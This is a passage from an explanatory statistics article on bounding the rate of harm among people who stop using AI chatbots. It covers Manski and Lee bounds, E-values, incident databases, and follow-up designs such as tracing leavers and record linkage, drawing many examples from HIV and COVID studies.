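Only the rate of harm among the missing users is unknown, and it must lie between 0 and 100%. Using those two extremes to calculate the overall rate gives its worst-case bounds, often called Manski bounds after the economist Charles Manski. Suppose a follow-up survey reaches 37.1% of users, the share who returned in the Character.AI cohort, and 10% of those reached have come to harm. If none of the missing users came to harm, the true overall rate is 0.371 × 10%, or 3.7%. If all of them did, it is 3.7% + 62.9%, or 66.6%.

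The gap between the bounds equals the share of people missing, here 62.9 points. A survey ten times as large with the same response rate would have the same gap. When two groups are compared, their gaps add together, because both groups have missing people. In the follow-up to the deactivation trial, 24% of one group and 34% of the other did not answer, so the worst-case range for a difference in any yes/no outcome is 58 points wide.

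Estimates of COVID-19 infection had the same problem. By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population, so the worst-case range for the infection rate was more than 99 percentage points wide. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) narrowed the range to between 0.1% and 51.7% by assuming that untested people were no more likely to have the virus than tested people. This was probably true, because testing rules usually required symptoms or close contact with a case. The upper end stayed high because tests missed some infections. Manski and Molinari allowed for up to 40% of negative results being wrong, and their assumption extends that uncertainty to untested people. A classifier that misses harmed users would widen a bound calculated from usage logs in the same way.

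### What extra assumptions buy

Monotone selection is the assumption that the missing people differ from the observed ones in a known direction. For AI products, the direction depends on the harm. If distress drives users out, the missing people are at least as likely to have been harmed as the observed ones, so the lower bound rises to the observed rate of 10%. If the harm is dependence, which keeps people using the product, the missing people may be less likely to have been harmed, and the upper bound falls to 10%.

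An analyst can also limit the size of the difference, by assuming that the rate among the missing is within some factor of the rate among the observed:

| Assumption about the missing 62.9% | Lowest true rate | Highest true rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 66.6% |
| Harmed at least as often as the observed | 10.0% | 66.6% |
| Harmed at most as often as the observed | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Rate within a factor of 2 | 6.9% | 16.3% |
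| Rate within a factor of 6 | 4.8% | 41.5% |

These assumptions can easily be wrong. In the Character.AI cohort, Zhang and colleagues disproportionately lost both contented users and heavy users, which could bias an estimate of unhappiness in either direction. Neither version of monotone selection is therefore a safe assumption for that cohort. A factor of 2 may also be far too small. *Adjusting Mortality for Loss to Follow-Up* estimates that patients who dropped out of five HIV treatment programmes in sub-Saharan Africa died at 6 to 23 times the rate of those who stayed in care.

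Without data on who leaves a similar product, an analyst can work backwards from a decision. If a company would withdraw a feature that harmed 20% of users, the harm rate among missing users would have to be about 26%, or 2.6 times the observed rate, to reach that threshold. People can then debate whether a ratio that high is plausible.

The share of starters ever harmed cannot, by definition, fall over time. Anyone harmed by month 6 has also been harmed by month 12, so an upper bound on the share for month 12 also applies to month 6. A good survey late in a study can therefore lower the upper bounds for earlier months.

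### Trials with unequal dropout

A randomized trial can lose more people from one group than from the other. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) describes bounds that the economist David Lee devised for this case. They concern the effect on people whose outcomes researchers would observe in either group. The group with less dropout also includes people who would have dropped out if assigned to the other group. The analyst can calculate how many from the difference in dropout, but can't identify them. The analyst therefore gets the two bounds by calculating the effect twice, first leaving out that number of people with the highest outcomes, then leaving out the same number with the lowest instead.

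Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, applied the method to an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. Everyone had Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. Half received standard training and half learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner". All were then asked to write a document. In the standard group, 123 of 194 people handed one in, and 76 of those (62%) got full marks. In the thought-partner group, 87 of 194 handed one in, and 67 of those (77%) got full marks.

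The analyst removes 36 of the 123 people to equalize the groups. If all 36 had full marks, 40 of the remaining 87 (46%) have them, and the new training appears to add 31 percentage points. If none of the 36 did, 76 of the remaining 87 (87%) have full marks, and the training appears to subtract 10 points, so the apparent gain of 15 points could be a loss.

Employees in the experiment also worked in pairs. Pairs told to follow a strict procedure for using Copilot together scored 5.0 points lower, out of 22, than pairs who worked as they liked. The Lee bounds put the difference between 3.3 and 7.0 points, which excludes zero. But the bounds do not correct for the time of day, and all the pairs with the strict procedure worked in the afternoon while the others worked in the morning.

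Lee's method requires its own form of monotonicity: group assignment can push people towards dropping out or towards staying, but not some one way and some the other. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) argues that this assumption may be too strong even among people with the same recorded characteristics. A chatbot redesign could violate it by keeping lonely users and driving away busy ones. The bounds also cover only people who would stay under both versions, and the people left out may be the ones a safety team most wants to know about.

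### How strong selection would have to be

Most comparisons of heavy and light users are not randomized. Smith and VanderWeele (2019), in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, show how far selection could inflate a risk ratio, which is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. They suppose that an unmeasured factor, such as loneliness, accounts for any difference in risk between those who stay and those who leave. Then:

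observed ratio / true ratio ≤ [a₁b₁ / (a₁ + b₁ − 1)] × [a₀b₀ / (a₀ + b₀ − 1)]

The subscript 1 stands for heavy users and 0 for light users. In each group, a is the most that the factor can multiply the risk of harm. For heavy users, b is the largest ratio by which any level of the factor is more common among those who stayed than among those who left. For light users, b is the largest ratio by which any level is more common among those who left than among those who stayed.

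Suppose that, among remaining users, heavy users have twice the depression risk of light users. If loneliness can triple the risk (a = 3) and the imbalance can be twofold (b = 2) in both groups, each bracket is 6/4 = 1.5 and their product is 2.25. The true ratio could be as low as 2/2.25 = 0.89, so selection could explain the whole association. If the analyst can also assume that in both groups the people who stayed are at higher risk than those who left, only the first bracket applies and the true ratio is at least 2/1.5 = 1.33.

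Very strong associations can pass this test. A study in Brazil linked Zika virus to microcephaly (an unusually small head at birth), with an odds ratio of 73.1. The study did not include pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion. Under assumptions similar in size to those above, Smith and VanderWeele calculated that correcting for selection bias would lower the ratio to no less than 48.4. *SelectionBias* (Zetterstrom and Waernbaum, 2023) provides software that calculates this bound, a tighter version of it, and one that uses only the observed data.

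The formula is less useful when the harm itself makes people leave. The unmeasured factor must then include whatever consequence of the harm made them leave, such as acute distress. That consequence may be so strongly associated with the harm that *a* is very large, and the bound then excludes very little.

### The E-value

The E-value answers a similar question about confounding. It is the minimum strength of association that an unmeasured confounder would need with both the exposure and the outcome to explain away a result, if the two associations were equally strong. A tutorial for epidemiologists, *Confounder Selection and Sensitivity Analyses to Unmeasured Confounding*, gives the formula for a risk ratio RR above 1:

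E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 2, the E-value is 3.4. For loneliness to fully explain such an association between heavy use and depression, it would have to be associated with both by risk ratios of at least 3.4, beyond anything the study had already adjusted for.

When a result has an E-value of 3.4, Smith and VanderWeele's general measure for selection, √RR + √(RR − √RR), is only 2.2. Selection involves four associations instead of two, so each can be weaker. The two measures are equal in some cases, such as when the analyst wants to know the effect only among people who stayed. A study may also have moderate amounts of several errors at once, and *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* (2020) offers a joint measure for confounding, selection and misclassification. All of these measures describe a ratio between two groups, so none of them gives the frequency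 of a harm.

In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) decline to set a threshold for a large E-value, because what counts as large depends on the subject and on what the study has measured. They recommend reporting the E-value for the confidence limit as well as for the estimate. If the confidence interval around a ratio of 2 began at 1.1, the E-value for that limit would be only 1.4.

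### Applying bounds to incident databases

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose using Manski bounds and E-values on incident databases to study whether a failure is more likely to cause harm when an AI system acts with less human oversight. They acknowledge that the AI Incident Database over-represents highly visible events, and they suggest bounding the true relationship under an assumed share of unreported incidents. They have not yet applied the idea to data.

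Manski bounds are hard to apply under this proposal because a database editor doesn't know how many incidents went unreported, whereas a survey team knows how many people did not reply. Srivastava and Sah's method also needs the number of deployments, a figure that seldom exists.

Suppose a database held 50 incidents from 10,000 highly automated systems and 10 from 10,000 systems with close human oversight, an observed ratio of 5. If up to 90% of incidents in either group went unreported, the true count could be from 50 to 500 in the first group and from 10 to 100 in the second, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.5 to 50.

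The E-value for a ratio of 5 is 9.5, which overstates how well the ratio withstands unequal reporting. Unequal reporting changes the counts directly, so if journalists were five times as likely to cover an incident when no human was involved, the true ratio would be 1. An analyst would do better to state how unequal reporting would have to be to explain the observed ratio, and then look for evidence on whether it is that unequal.

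### Enrolling people at first use

Better data can narrow the bounds without such assumptions. The most complete design enrols people on the day they first use a product and keeps surveying them even if they stop using it. It prevents left truncation and length-biased sampling, because someone who quits after a day is as likely to enter the study as someone who stays for years. It still misses people who decline to join or stop replying. Some new users will have used another chatbot or an older account before, so the first survey has to ask about earlier use.

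Estimating a harm rate of 2% to within half a percentage point requires about 3,000 people with known outcomes. At the Character.AI study's return rate, researchers would have to enrol about 8,100 people, and the 5,100 who did not return could still differ from those who did. Much of that study's loss came from people leaving the recruitment platform, so a new study should collect its own contact details. HIV clinics in Kenya, for example, fill in a card for each new patient that records contact information and includes a map to the patient's home.

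Users may object to a company keeping their contact details after they quit. An independent research group could hold the details separately from any conversations and let people withdraw at any time. This reduces the risk of misuse, but people who want no further contact will still be missing from the data.

### Tracing a random sample of leavers

Finding everyone who left is usually too expensive, but researchers may be able to afford to find a random sample of them, which statisticians call double sampling. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (Levis, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) develops this method for health records in which the missing outcomes may depend on things nobody recorded, a problem that ordinary weighting cannot correct for.

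HIV programmes have used it on a large scale. *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment* (Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues, 2018) covered 165,464 patients in Zambia, of whom 28,111 had stopped attending. Health workers searched for a random sample of 2,892 of those who had stopped, by phone, bicycle and motorcycle, making at least three attempts to find each one. They found out whether the patient was alive in 75% of cases. Including these results raised the estimate of two-year mortality from 1.9% to 7.0%.

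When staff trace only some of the people who drop out of a programme, those they find have to represent the ones nobody looked for. In a Kenyan programme, 3,624 patients dropped out and staff located 621. *Sampling-Based Approaches to Improve Estimation of Mortality among Patient Dropouts* (Yiannoutsos, An and colleagues, 2008) shows that only adding the newly discovered deaths raised the estimate of one-year mortality from 1.7% to 2.8%. Giving each located patient extra weight to represent the others raised it to between 9% and 10%.

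*Comparison of Methods for Correction of Mortality Estimates for Loss to Follow-Up* compared the method's results in Uganda with those from a research cohort that staff had followed closely. One-year mortality was 5.6% before correction, 11.2% after correction and 15.6% in the research cohort. By the third year, the corrected figure was 18.5%, against 19.0% in the research cohort. This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the method is accurate, because the cohorts contained different patients.

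For an AI product, suppose 10,000 people start and 5,000 leave. The harm rate among the 5,000 who stay is known to be 2%. Without data on leavers, the overall rate could be anywhere from 1% to 51%. The provider picks 200 leavers at random, finds them all, and learns that 20 (10%) came to harm. The 95% confidence interval for leavers is:

10% ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 200) = 10% ± 4.2 points

Leavers are half of the starters, so the overall estimate is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%, with an interval half as wide:

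| Information about the 5,000 leavers | Lowest overall rate | Highest overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 51.0% |
| 200 sampled, all found | 3.9% | 8.1% |
| 200 sampled, 150 found, worst case for the other 50 | 2.9% | 20.5% |

The last row assumes that 15 of the 150 people found came to harm, and allows for both sampling error and the missing 50. A larger sample would reduce the sampling error, but the range would still run from 4.8% to 17.3% if a quarter of leavers could never be found. Extra money is therefore better spent on finding more of the 200 than on sampling more people.

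*Cost of using a patient tracer to reduce loss to follow-up* (Rosen and Ketlhapile, 2010) reports that tracing patients who appeared to have left a Johannesburg clinic cost about $18 per person sought in 2009. The tracer, who worked almost entirely by phone, found out what had happened to 260 of 493 patients, and did better with those whose immune systems had been stronger at their last visit. Of the 260, 79 had moved to another clinic and 29 had never missed an appointment, contrary to the clinic's records. People who appear to have stopped using a chatbot may likewise be using a new account or a rival product.

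Contact can also change what people do. The Johannesburg tracer persuaded 20 patients to return, which was one of the aims, but a message to someone who had struggled to give up a chatbot could cause a relapse. An independent body could send the message, without a link to the product, to people who had agreed at sign-up to be contacted once. In a Zambian study, *The effect of tracer contact on return to care*, the ethics committee let researchers analyse clinic records without further consent, but tracers obtained written consent from patients they met in person.

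### Exit surveys and linked records

An exit survey asks people who close an account why they are leaving. It costs little and can supply the reasons for departure that g-methods need. It misses everyone who stops opening the app without closing their account, as well as any harm that appears later. People may resent questions that delay their departure, so the survey should come after the account has closed. It can also ask permission to contact them in six months, which would make later tracing easier.

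Record linkage can reveal what later happens to former users without surveying them. With consent, researchers match a person's usage to health or employment records. This keeps people who would stop replying to a survey in the study, but it still misses those who refuse consent and any harm that doesn't lead to a recorded event. If one user in 1,000 has a psychiatric admission each year, 20,000 linked users would yield about 20 cases in a year, enough to place the annual rate between roughly 0.6 and 1.5 per 1,000.

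Nyakato, Schomaker and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting mortality estimates among children and youth on antiretroviral therapy*, used both tracing and record linkage to follow up young HIV patients who had stopped attending their clinics. Of the patients located by tracing in five African countries, 13.4% had died. Of those matched to health service records in South Africa's Western Cape, only 3.4% had a recorded death. The patients differed between the two places, and the linked records omitted deaths outside health facilities. Linkage was better at showing who had moved to another clinic, so the two methods can complement each other.

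Combining intimate conversations with medical records would create an unusually sensitive dataset. In the Western Cape, an authorised staff member matched the records and removed identifying details before researchers received the data. An AI study could do the same, and could link only monthly hours of use instead of the conversations. Someone might still be identifiable from an unusual combination of dates and diagnoses, and people with the most to hide may refuse to take part.

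### Withdrawing or delaying access at random

Random assignment addresses the bias that arises because people choose whether to use a system. However, a trial that pays established users to stop, as in the deactivation experiment, or assigns newcomers to start still misses people who left before it began.

A company can also release a feature to different users at randomly chosen dates and compare those who have it with those still waiting. This removes the difference between eager early adopters and everyone else, provided the analysis keeps all users in their assigned groups, including those who quit. Detecting a rise in harm from 2% to 3% would take about 3,800 people with known outcomes in each group. The comparison ends when the waiting group gets the feature, so a three-month delay is too short to detect a harm that takes a year to appear.

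Critics may object that randomizing the order of a release means experimenting on people without their knowledge. But companies already release features in stages, and randomizing the order need not make anyone wait longer on average. Surveys about users' mental health still require consent. Nor does this argument justify delaying a safety feature that the company has good reason to think works, because the delay would expose people to avoidable harm.

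### Asking the general population

A survey of the general population samples people instead of accounts, so it can reach people who quit years ago, switched products or never used AI. It also does not depend on a provider's cooperation. For similar reasons, researchers recommended random testing of the population for COVID-19.

Former users may be a small part of such a sample. If 4% of adults had given up companion chatbots, a survey of 10,000 would include about 400 former users, enough to estimate a 10% harm rate to within about 3 points. The survey would miss anyone who had died or was in hospital, and people in distress may be less willing to answer. Former users may also misremember how much they used a chatbot or fail to connect a later problem with it.

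An anonymous survey raises fewer privacy concerns than the other designs, but nobody can check its answers against usage records. Researchers could ask each respondent for permission to obtain that person's logs from the provider. Comparing the survey answers would then show whether people who agree report different rates of harm from people who refuse.
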